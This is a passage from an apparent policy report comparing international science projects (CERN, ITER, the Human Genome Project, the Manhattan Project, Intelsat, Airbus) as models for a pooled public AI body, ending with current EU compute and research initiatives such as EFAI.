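To measure the benefit to suppliers, Florio and colleagues relied on older surveys in which companies estimated how much a CERN contract had helped them. These suggested that each euro of high-tech orders led to about three euros of extra sales to other customers. At the average profit margin of 13.1%, that is about 39 cents of extra profit. CERN deliberately taught some of its suppliers. According to Schopper, it often built a prototype itself before signing a contract, then gave the company everything it had learned and kept its own experts in touch during production.

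The estimate of a net gain is fragile. Florio and colleagues charged the LHC with only 10% of CERN's general administrative costs, reasoning that CERN would have paid the rest anyway. They found that the net gain disappeared once this share reached 75%. Schopper thinks the uncertainty in this share alone is about as large as the whole net gain. The value placed on free software is also questionable. About €2.8 billion of the benefit comes from GEANT4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter and that hospitals use to study radiation damage. Florio and colleagues reached this figure by assuming that each research centre that had not helped write the program would otherwise have paid the full cost of developing an equivalent. Some would surely have bought something cheaper or gone without.

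The largest benefit, training, is also doubtful. *The Social Value of Dark Energy* (2023), a critique of this kind of accounting, calls its size speculative because much of it lies in the future, and notes that higher pay is a private benefit to the researchers. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), prepared for CERN's proposed next collider, estimates the gain at 2% to 10% of lifetime salary for a young researcher who stays for just under four years. Florio and Giffoni (2022) found a 94% chance of a net benefit from an upgrade of the LHC, but they used much the same method.

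None of these studies can value the physics itself. Florio and colleagues set the value of unpredictable uses of new discoveries at zero, which probably makes their total too low. They also didn't ask what else €13.5 billion of research money could have achieved.

Side effects like these would affect frontier AI more if they came from an AI body. An additional lab would train people to build frontier models, and many would later move to the leading companies, as CERN's students move to industry. A safety-only or applied body would teach different skills, though some of them, such as running a large data centre, are useful to any AI developer.

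### ITER, a reactor made in pieces

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which powerful magnets hold gas far hotter than the Sun's core. It should produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts used to heat the gas, but it won't generate electricity.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in 1985. Seven members signed the final ITER agreement in 2006: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to the ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), Europe covers almost half of the construction costs and the other six share the rest equally. The members contribute mostly finished components rather than money, because each wants its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor.

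The ring-shaped chamber consists of nine sectors, five made by European companies and four by South Korean companies. Europe delivered its last one in October 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). Two sets of manufacturers had to learn the same difficult job, and their sectors had to fit together closely enough to weld. When some early sectors turned out to have the wrong dimensions along their edges, the ITER Organization had to work through the supplying member's agency and couldn't simply switch suppliers. Each member's agency has its own budget and contractors, so a design change can require several agencies to renegotiate their contracts.

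It is much harder to say how much delay the division of work caused. The ITER Organization blames the pandemic, components that nobody had made before, quality problems and overly optimistic planning. It doesn't list the division of work, but it depends on seven governments and has little reason to criticise the arrangement they chose. Dividing the work probably made quality problems slower to fix. An outside management review in 2013 recommended aligning the interests of the central organisation and the members' agencies.

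CERN's detectors suggest that shared construction can work. Schopper describes how institutes in many countries supplied parts for the LEP detectors, partly because governments wanted the components made at home. CERN paid only about 15% of the roughly €500 million cost, but it appointed a technical coordinator for each detector and could refuse an experiment. The institutes also needed the detectors to work for their own research, whereas a company making ITER parts under a national contract does not need ITER for research.

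ITER's founders expected it to start in 2016. A plan made in that year moved the start to 2025, and the current plan dates from 2024:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2034, followed by 27 months of research |
| Full electric current in the hot gas | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of operation with the main fusion fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

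The nine-year slip in the first row overstates the setback, since the machine that starts in 2034 will be much more complete. The later milestones moved by three or four years. Assembly has recently gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of nine main modules almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they installed the seventh in November 2026.

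Nobody can give an exact total cost for ITER, because each member pays its own manufacturers. Gizmodo cites an estimate of more than $22 billion, about four times the first estimates. Europe's share of the construction cost rose 82% from the amount approved in 2010, to €12 billion in 2008 prices (Agence Europe, *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*; Research Professional News, *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns*, 2018). By October 2025, auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, though that figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, 2026).

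The spending also has side effects. Fusion for Energy's *F4E Highlights 2025* (2026) counts at least 3,000 European companies and laboratories that have received contracts since 2007, worth over €7 billion in total. These figures measure spending, however, and are weak evidence of what the companies learned. ITER has also kept its members working together through severe political conflict. Russia was still a partner in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026).

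### Private fusion companies

ITER had no strong commercial rival when its members signed the agreement, but it has several now. By mid-2025 private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion, according to their trade association. One of the largest, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. In 2021 the two tested a large magnet made from a newer superconducting material, which reached 20 tesla, compared with 12 for ITER's largest magnets. With stronger magnets, a much smaller reactor can produce the same power. In 2025 Commonwealth expected to start its own tokamak in 2027, seven years before ITER's planned start.

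ITER couldn't easily adopt the new material because its members had settled the design and divided up the work years earlier. A project that takes decades to build has to choose its technology early, while a new company can start with the best available. ITER's managers switched the chamber's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten in the 2024 plan, but replacing the magnets would have meant designing another reactor.

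The companies have not yet proved that they can do better. *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (nuclear-news, November 2026) reported that nobody had built a fusion reactor that generates more power than it consumes. Private tokamaks also depend on decades of public research, including work done for ITER. ITER may therefore have sped up fusion by training suppliers and publishing physics, even if a company reaches ITER's main goal first. Governments no longer rely on ITER alone. Feore reports that the European Commission's fusion strategy of December 2026 favours no particular technology, and Britain is planning its own reactor.

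An additional AI lab would face strong competitors from its first day, unlike ITER, which had a long head start. If the lab's members divided the work on a data centre into national contracts, or chose its chips and training methods years in advance, it would probably have the same problems as ITER.

### The Human Brain Project

In a survey of European AI policy, Stix (2021) named the Human Brain Project alongside CERN as a possible model for large AI collaborations. The Human Brain Project started in October 2013 as one of the European Union's first two "flagships", projects meant to last about ten years and cost about €1 billion each. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, had promised to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer within a decade. The European Commission would pay about half, and national governments and research institutes would provide the rest.

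Many neuroscientists thought nobody yet knew enough about the brain to simulate it. The dispute became public in 2014, when the Human Brain Project's leaders dropped research on cognition from the core of their plans for the next phase. More than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission that July, and hundreds more soon joined. They threatened to boycott the project and asked for an independent review of its science and management. If the project couldn't be fixed, they wanted the money to go to individual researchers.

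A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of Germany's Jülich research centre, largely agreed with the critics in March 2015. It found that the project had raised unrealistic expectations and damaged its scientific credibility. It also found that power was too concentrated, since Markram belonged both to the bodies that made decisions and to those meant to advise on them. The project's directors had already voted to dissolve its three-person executive committee. Under new leaders, the project restored its research on cognition and focused on shared tools, which became a digital research platform called EBRAINS.

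The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having spent about €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. It had produced detailed brain atlases, computers modelled loosely on nerve cells, and personalised brain models that doctors were testing to guide epilepsy surgery, but it had not simulated a human brain. Researchers disagreed about whether this was worth the money. Some valued the tools and the contacts between fields, while critics thought the results were fragmented and had not led to a new understanding of the brain.

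CERN had an easier task in one respect, because particle physicists usually agreed that the next step was a more powerful machine. They could argue about its details and then all use it. Neuroscientists had no such agreement and no single instrument that they all needed. When the Human Brain Project made one group's theory the plan for European neuroscience, all the other groups had a reason to oppose it.

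AI researchers also disagree about whether larger models will be enough or new ideas are needed. An additional lab that pursued only one approach could repeat the Human Brain Project's early mistakes. The Centre for Future Generations would reduce that risk by having its lab pursue several approaches at once. An applied body could copy what worked in the project's later years by building atlases, datasets and tools that researchers can use whatever theory they hold.

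### Consensus and the speed of decisions

CERN's council can decide many matters by majority vote, but Frazier notes that it aims for consensus and usually achieves it. Schopper writes that no country or institute is in charge of the detector collaborations, and that members make decisions by agreement. Deciding by consensus worked, though it sounds slow, partly because governments limited what they had to agree on. They settled the total budget and the main projects, and left most other choices to the scientists and managers.

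ITER's members have much more to settle, since a new schedule can change what each must build and pay for. The ITER Organization says it was clear from October 2020 that the machine would not start in 2025. Its managers proposed a new plan to the members in June 2024, almost four years later. They spent part of that time diagnosing faulty components, and when they announced the plan, the extra €5 billion it required was still under review (ITER Organization's *Press conference*).

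A four-year wait would badly damage an additional AI lab, whose competitors release several new models a year. It would matter less for an applied body that maintains medical datasets. In an exclusive body, disagreement among members will slow the frontier if they need consensus before each larger training run, but will let a run continue if they need consensus to stop it.

### Colliders and chips

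A large training run, like a particle collision, requires a concentration of equipment. Thousands of chips must work on the same model at once, so a hundred small data centres are a poor substitute for one big one. But the chips can also be divided among many smaller experiments, rented by the hour or sold. Several companies already own larger clusters than most governments could afford. Pooling resources would therefore give public researchers access to a kind of equipment that already exists, rather than a unique machine like the one CERN gave physicists.

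Colliders also stay useful for decades. The Proton Synchrotron of 1959 still accelerates protons on their way to the LHC. AI chips remain usable for several years, but their makers release much better ones every year or two, so older chips soon stop being competitive for the largest training runs. If the largest training run triples every year, as in the earlier example of the MAGIC consortium, a data centre designed to match the largest run at the time ministers approved it could manage only one twenty-seventh of the largest run when it opened three years later. The LHC, by contrast, opened more than three years late and was still the world's most powerful collider.

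CERN's fixed annual budget would therefore suit an AI body better than ITER's single design, because the body could keep buying or renting new chips. But CERN's habit of extending the schedule when costs overrun would not suit an additional frontier lab at all. Safety researchers and applied scientists could cope better with delay, because much of their work doesn't need the largest models.

Open publication is harder to transfer to AI. CERN sends its data to 170 data centres in 36 countries, and it loses nothing if a physicist in another country uses the data to make a discovery. An additional AI lab that published its weights would make its model available to many more users, including armies and criminals. If it kept the weights secret, it would lack much of the openness that attracts outside scientists to CERN. ITER's arrangement would be risky too, since its members take part to learn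 how to build the technology themselves. A frontier AI body on those terms could create several new national competitors.

A safety-only body could publish much more, including most tests and methods for making models reliable. It would still have to protect any company models it held, and would probably withhold some findings about dangerous abilities.

### Was CERN a special case?

Frazier argues that the conditions behind CERN are unlikely to recur. Its founders were neighbours with similar values, at a time when enthusiasm for international institutions was unusually high. They also agreed on what the laboratory was for. Particle collisions had no obvious use as weapons or products, so members had little to lose by sharing everything. With AI, governments expect military and commercial advantages. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China, and Frazier points out that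 US law keeps even citizens of Japan, a close ally, out of some sensitive research.

Frazier concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice and that a body like the UN's climate panel, which assesses existing research, is more realistic. His objection is weaker against a body with a narrow purpose, such as one that works only on safety. He thinks governments might share more data, compute and staff with a similar body, one that studied only the risks of AI, because they could be confident that nothing they shared would help another member's army or companies.

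Konrad Seifert, who defends the idea of a CERN for AI, replies that CERN's founding was much less harmonious than it looks now. Full ratification came almost four and a half years after the first public proposal in December 1949. The British worried about what else the money could be spent on, and Niels Bohr doubted that such a large project was feasible. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi spent years persuading governments and scientists across Europe. In Seifert's reading, American officials backed the plan partly to bring West Germany into European science and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, since a laboratory without reactors would keep physicists busy with harmless work. Seifert calls his account a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research, so his claims about American motives should be treated with caution.

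If he is right, governments with conflicting interests can still found a laboratory when someone works hard enough to bring them together. But his history also supports part of Frazier's case. CERN's founders could leave out reactors, the most dangerous part of nuclear research, and still have a worthwhile laboratory. A safety-only or applied body could similarly avoid building stronger models, but an additional lab or an exclusive body could not, because that is its main work.

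Schopper is more hopeful about copying CERN's methods and suggests they might even suit industrial projects. But he also says that cooperation in basic research is relatively easy because there is no military or industrial secrecy, both of which exist in frontier AI.

Even with all its advantages, CERN needed almost ten years to get from the first public proposal to its first world-leading accelerator. Ten years before December 2026, nobody had published the transformer architecture. An AI body could start faster by renting compute and using existing models, as Zhang and colleagues proposed for their institute, but it would then depend on the companies that supply them.

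## Projects that faced a rival: the genome, the atomic bomb, Intelsat and Airbus

Neither CERN nor ITER had a commercial rival when it began, whereas an AI body would start behind companies that already lead the field. Four other projects were closer to that position. The Human Genome Project competed with a company. Scientists on the Manhattan Project believed they were racing Nazi Germany to the atomic bomb. Intelsat pooled communications satellites while an American telephone company was planning its own network, and Airbus competed with the American aircraft makers.

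### The genome before the race

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, and sequencing it means working out the order of its chemical letters. The human genome has about 3 billion of them. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. American government agencies paid for most of the work. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, was the main funder of the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, and laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and later China also took part. The partners met in Bermuda in 1996 and agreed to put raw data on the internet immediately and not to patent it (Morgan, 2011, *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*). Laboratories that refused these terms could not stay in the project.

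In late 1994, more than a year before that meeting, John Sulston of the Sanger Centre and Bob Waterston of Washington University in St Louis, who headed the two most productive laboratories, had proposed going much faster. They wanted to produce a draft of most of the genome by about 2001, with 99.9% accuracy instead of the usual 99.99%, and correct it later. Sulston (2002) writes in *Megalomania*, a chapter of his memoir, that nobody seriously challenged the arithmetic. The funders still held back. Some people feared that scientists would lose interest in finishing the sequence once they had a draft. Others asked what would happen to dozens of smaller laboratories if two or three large ones took most of the money. Sequencing was also getting cheaper, so waiting a few years would save money. The Sanger Centre eventually got enough to sequence one-sixth of the genome, half of what Sulston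 had wanted.

A plan for a fast draft therefore existed well before the project had a serious rival. The consortium had so many partners that it struggled to concentrate the work in a few of them.

### Celera enters

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years. Its backer, Perkin-Elmer, invested at least $300 million and owned the maker of the sequencing machines that almost all genome laboratories used. The public laboratories first mapped large pieces of DNA and then sequenced them one at a time. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once and use computers to fit the fragments together. It intended to make money by selling genetic information.

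The public project changed its schedule twice within a year:

| Plan | Draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

People who ran the project disagreed about what caused the changes. Mark Guyer, an official at the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), said of the 1998 change that "it would not have happened" without Celera's announcement (Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA*). But NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) credits a year and a half of planning, which must have begun before Celera's announcement. For the second change, NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* cites good results from three years of trials.

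The timing of the funding suggests that rivalry mattered a great deal. According to Sulston's *Rivals* (2002), the Wellcome Trust doubled the Sanger Centre's funding five days after news of Venter's plan broke. Sulston's team had prepared the funding request months earlier, and he had made a similar one in 1995 without getting the full amount. Rivalry can't fully explain the change, because machines had improved since 1995 and the trials had gone well. Celera's entry probably brought the finished sequence forward by less than two years. Its effect on the draft may have been larger, since the funders had declined to pay for a fast draft when they had no competitor.

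The race also made the project less international. Sulston's *Playing Politics* (2002) describes how the five largest laboratories, four American and one British, agreed on the faster schedule in February 1999 without consulting the others. A German laboratory that had expected to sequence about 7% of the genome learned that it would retain its share only if it kept up. By June 2000 the five had produced about 82% of the sequence, according to NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000). More than 60% of the sequence was produced in the previous six months.

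Even so, pooling brought in the Wellcome Trust, a funder over which Congress had no power. Venter suggested that the public laboratories leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead, and Sulston feared that Congress would agree and cut off the money. Sulston was not a neutral witness, but a body with several independent funders is still harder to close when a company claims it can do the same work more cheaply.

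Both sides also bought the same new sequencing machines, at $300,000 each, and Perkin-Elmer's chief executive later boasted that launching Celera had "set off an arms race". Celera used the public project's data as well. *The slide rule and the calculator* (2001), a comment in the journal *Genome Biology*, argues that Celera didn't really need the data and had the better method. Three leaders of the public project criticised Celera's results in a 2002 journal article, and Celera's scientists published a reply (Maher, in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*). If the critics were right, the public project had helped its competitor keep up the pressure on it.

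In AI the roles would be reversed, because the companies are already established and the public body would be the newcomer. Its arrival could lead the companies to spend more and release rougher work sooner, as Celera's did with the public laboratories. It would need to be a credible competitor, as Celera was from the start because it planned to match the world's entire output of raw sequence. The genome project could correct its draft later, but a company that released an unsafe AI system might not be able to correct the mistake.

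### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera stopped sequencing in 2001, when it published an incomplete draft. It controlled the data on some genes until the public laboratories resequenced them. Academics could study these genes and publish their results, but anyone selling a product based on the data needed a licence.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this episode to measure how restrictions affect later research. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes under these terms, for at most two years. Williams first compared them with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications linking them to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for the other genes. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests for 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

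That comparison could be misleading, because the public laboratories had deliberately sequenced many medically important genes early. Williams therefore followed individual genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene didn't predict its group, so the timing was probably close to random. Publications about the two groups soon became equally frequent, but years later scientists still knew less about the second group. Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

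This doesn't show that Celera slowed genetics as a whole, because Williams took Celera's entry as given and did not estimate how much it had sped up sequencing, a benefit that could outweigh the loss. Other kinds of property right may do less harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation. One possible reason is that patents didn't restrict access to the data the way Celera's contracts did.

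The results support open release by an applied body, whose datasets would be useful mainly because others could build on them. They also suggest that even a short period of restricted access can leave a lasting gap in knowledge. An exclusive body that withheld its models from outsiders for a year or two might set back outside safety research for longer than that.

### The atomic bomb

The US Army took over American work on the atomic bomb in 1942 and tested one in July 1945. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. More than four-fifths of the money went to factories in Tennessee and Washington State that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4%.

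Concentrating resources very probably brought the bomb forward by years. No university or company would have built the necessary factories during the war. Germany, which had started with excellent physicists, spent far less and never got a nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Britain decided to build its own bomb in 1947 and took almost six years, even though it already knew that a bomb would work.

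The Manhattan Project was large enough to try several methods at once. It enriched uranium in three ways and also made plutonium, because nobody knew which method would succeed. When the planned plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, Los Alamos reorganised around a different design and tested it a year later. Unlike the Human Brain Project in its early years, the Manhattan Project concentrated money in one project without relying on one idea.

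British scientists contributed most at the beginning. In 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and would need much less uranium than many had assumed, which helped persuade American officials to treat the work as urgent. The United States later restricted what it shared, until Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. About two dozen members of a British mission then worked at Los Alamos, while Canada supplied uranium and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal. But the United States remained in charge, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most sharing. Allies that join an American-led AI project could also lose access to its research.

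The scientists mainly feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the British mission, left Los Alamos soon afterwards because he no longer had a reason to be there, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and work continued at full speed until the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

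The project's momentum isn't the only explanation, since the war against Japan was still going on and officials had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943. The episode is still evidence against an assumption behind some plans for an exclusive AI body. *Racing to the Precipice* and Forethought's proposal both suggest that a project with a large lead could slow down without being overtaken. The Manhattan Project's leaders didn't slow down when they learned that their lead was much larger than they had thought.

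Secrecy didn't keep the lead for long either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Theodore Hall, a young American at Los Alamos, also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. It was tested in August 1949, when American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets only one or two years, because they still had to find uranium and build factories. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. An exclusive body that gathered the best models in one place would therefore have to be much harder to penetrate than Los Alamos was.

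### The Baruch plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the plan, which built on a State Department committee's report. The committee had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to judge whether each country was using its plants for energy or weapons. If the authority alone could operate such plants, any plant run by a single country would be a clear violation. The authority would also do advanced nuclear research, so that its staff would recognise new dangers. It would have been an exclusive body, much like the MAGIC consortium proposed for AI.

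The plan failed because the two most important countries disagreed about the order of its steps. The United States would give up its bombs only after international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, also rejected Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent it was never carried out.

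An exclusive AI body would face the same problem if one country had a clear lead. The leader would be reluctant to give up its advantage before the controls had been shown to work, and the country behind it would hesitate to accept controls that might make its disadvantage permanent.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, is the best precedent for states pooling a technology of both commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history, but Forethought thinks well of the model and has based its plan for an international AGI project on it.

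In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites but was behind the Soviet Union in the space race. It wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. The telephone company AT&T planned a satellite network, but that network would mainly have served rich countries, where most calls were made. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

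Each Intelsat member's expected use of the system determined both how much it invested and how many votes it had. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the first agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. It could block any decision, but to pass important ones it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. If the members couldn't agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, that requirement dropped to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't block it indefinitely. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

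This arrangement was much better for speed than ITER's. One company managed the system, and it chose contractors by competition instead of dividing the work between countries. Members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies matched the competition on price and quality. The founders also signed a temporary agreement and put off the hardest questions. Members negotiated the permanent agreement from 1969 to 1971. Satellites were already in service when it took effect in 1973, with a cap of 40% on the American share.

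Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. It led the market for international satellite communications from the start and kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. It is less clear that pooling made the technology arrive sooner. COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before the other countries signed, so that satellite would probably have flown anyway. Forethought thinks AT&T's network would have been the fastest way to connect some countries, though not the whole world. Any delay was probably short, since in 1963 and 1964 NASA had successfully tested the kind of satellite Intelsat used.

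Pooling mainly changed the type of satellite the world got. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the equator, so poorer countries could use simpler equipment. Developing countries therefore probably got satellite links years earlier than they would have from AT&T.

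Intelsat's partial exclusivity caused problems later. Its first agreement ruled out separate regional systems. When France and Germany built a satellite called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they didn't use it commercially. This was one reason European governments developed their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and became a leading commercial launcher in the 1980s. Competition from other satellite systems eventually forced Intelsat to cut its prices, which suggests its monopoly had kept them high. Its members privatised it in 2001. An exclusive AI body could likewise give excluded countries a reason to build what they would otherwise have bought.

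### Airbus

Of the four projects, Airbus is the most like an additional AI lab. In the 1960s American companies made most of the world's large airliners, and no European company could afford to challenge them alone. France and Germany agreed in 1969 to build a wide-body airliner, the A300, and set up Airbus the following year. Spain joined soon after. Britain, which had left the government partnership over costs, rejoined in 1979. Governments lent Airbus much of the money to develop new aircraft, and Airbus repaid the loans from sales if it sold enough planes.

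Airbus struggled to find buyers at first. The A300 entered service in 1974, but in the mid-1970s Airbus went more than a year without a new order. In 1977 it lent four aircraft to Eastern Air Lines for six months, almost free, to win its first major American customer. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding. Governments were patient partly because an airliner design can sell for decades. A new AI lab would have far less time, because a model that trails its competitors may be obsolete within a year. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a budget for only the first three years of its proposed lab.

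Sharing the work between countries caused trouble at Airbus too, even though the partners had merged into a single company in 2001. In 2006 workers in Toulouse discovered that wiring prepared in Hamburg didn't fit the A380, the company's largest airliner, partly because the two sites used different versions of the same design software. Deliveries fell about two years behind schedule.

Airbus probably sped up some improvements in airliners. In 1988 its A320 became the first airliner in service with digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. Boeing introduced a similar system on its 777 in 1995. It is harder to say how much competition there would have been without Airbus. Airbus took sales from Lockheed, which stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and from McDonnell Douglas, which merged with Boeing in 1997, so the publicly backed newcomer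 didn't permanently raise the number of large competitors.

The rivalry also harmed safety. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing quickly responded by updating its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Two of the resulting 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators named the pressure to compete with Airbus as one cause, along with Boeing's faulty design assumptions and weak government oversight. This is roughly what race models predict when a strong competitor is close behind. Still, flying became much safer during the decades Airbus and Boeing competed, partly because regulators must approve every new type of aircraft. An additional AI lab would be less dangerous if governments could stop it or its competitors from releasing an unsafe model.

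### Comparing the four projects

| Project | Rival | Secrecy | Exclusivity | Probable effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Celera, from 1998 | Very low; daily release of data | None | Faster, with rivalry saving up to two years |
| Manhattan Project | A German programme that proved weak | Very high, but spies broke it | Complete within the United States, none abroad | Faster by years |
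| Intelsat | AT&T's planned network, then regional systems | Low among members | Members barred from rival systems at first | Little change for rich countries, faster global coverage |
| Airbus | Boeing and other American companies | Normal for a business | None | Slow at first, then faster through competition |

These four projects are famous largely because they succeeded, which makes pooling resources look better than it is. A fairer sample would include the European Launcher Development Organisation, which tried in the 1960s to build a satellite rocket with a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage. It never put a satellite into orbit, and its members abandoned the rocket in 1973. Another failure was Unidata, a French, German and Dutch computer partnership meant to compete with IBM, which collapsed in 1975 after two years.

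Even with the failures included, there are too few cases to separate the effect of a project's design from the effects of its budget, its technology and the urgency its members felt. The Manhattan Project was secret, centralised, lavishly funded and run during a war, and any of these could explain its speed. The cases are also poor evidence on whether an international body could deliberately slow a technology, since none of the four projects tried to. The Baruch plan would have tested that, but states never adopted it.

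## What public AI projects have achieved so far

Governments have been pooling money and computers for AI for several years, mostly in Europe. They have bought supercomputers together, paid for open language models and tested companies' models jointly. None of these projects has yet produced a model that led the field.

### Supercomputers and gigafactories

Since 2018 the EU, its member states and several neighbours have bought supercomputers together through an organisation called EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in western Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. EuroHPC has also selected 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help.

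An AI factory is small by the companies' standards. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), a plan from the Centre for Future Generations, calculated that the EU's €400 million limit on computing investment per factory would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. OpenAI was already building clusters with more than 100,000. JUPITER is bigger than a typical factory, but AI researchers have to share it with people who simulate the climate or new materials.

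In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger data centres, called "gigafactories". EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) describes this as a €30 billion programme. Each gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion of investment. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". The owners will therefore need paying customers, so a gigafactory will be a supplier to AI developers rather than a research body.

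### A laboratory for seven countries

Two other European programmes pay for research itself. The Commission started RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. It supports scientists who use AI in their own fields, so it resembles an applied body. In October 2026 the Commission began collecting pledges for RAISE from companies and foundations, including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that donors can give access to advanced models, computing capacity, data or training instead of money. RAISE can give a biologist a much better model than the EU could build for €107 million, but Europe's scientists will still depend on the companies for access.

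The Commission also announced a Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025, to bring companies and researchers together on the most advanced models. A more concrete plan followed on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes EFAI as a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. It will be non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027.

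EFAI would be the closest thing yet to an additional lab, but its computing allowance is modest. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of French press coverage, gives the allowance as 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the kind of chip that trains AI models. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all year. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations (FLOP) a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that maximum. With H100-like chips, EFAI would get about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. EFAI would need three and a half years of its full allowance to match that one model, or about 17 months if its chips were two and a half times as fast.

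EFAI's founders may not want to try. Le Fil IA reports that the lab will study new designs, such as models of the physical world. A lab can test many of these in small experiments. Long-term public funding is less certain. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports that European founders and scientists wrote to the Commission two weeks before the launch to ask for a dedicated AI budget.

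### The Commission and its critics

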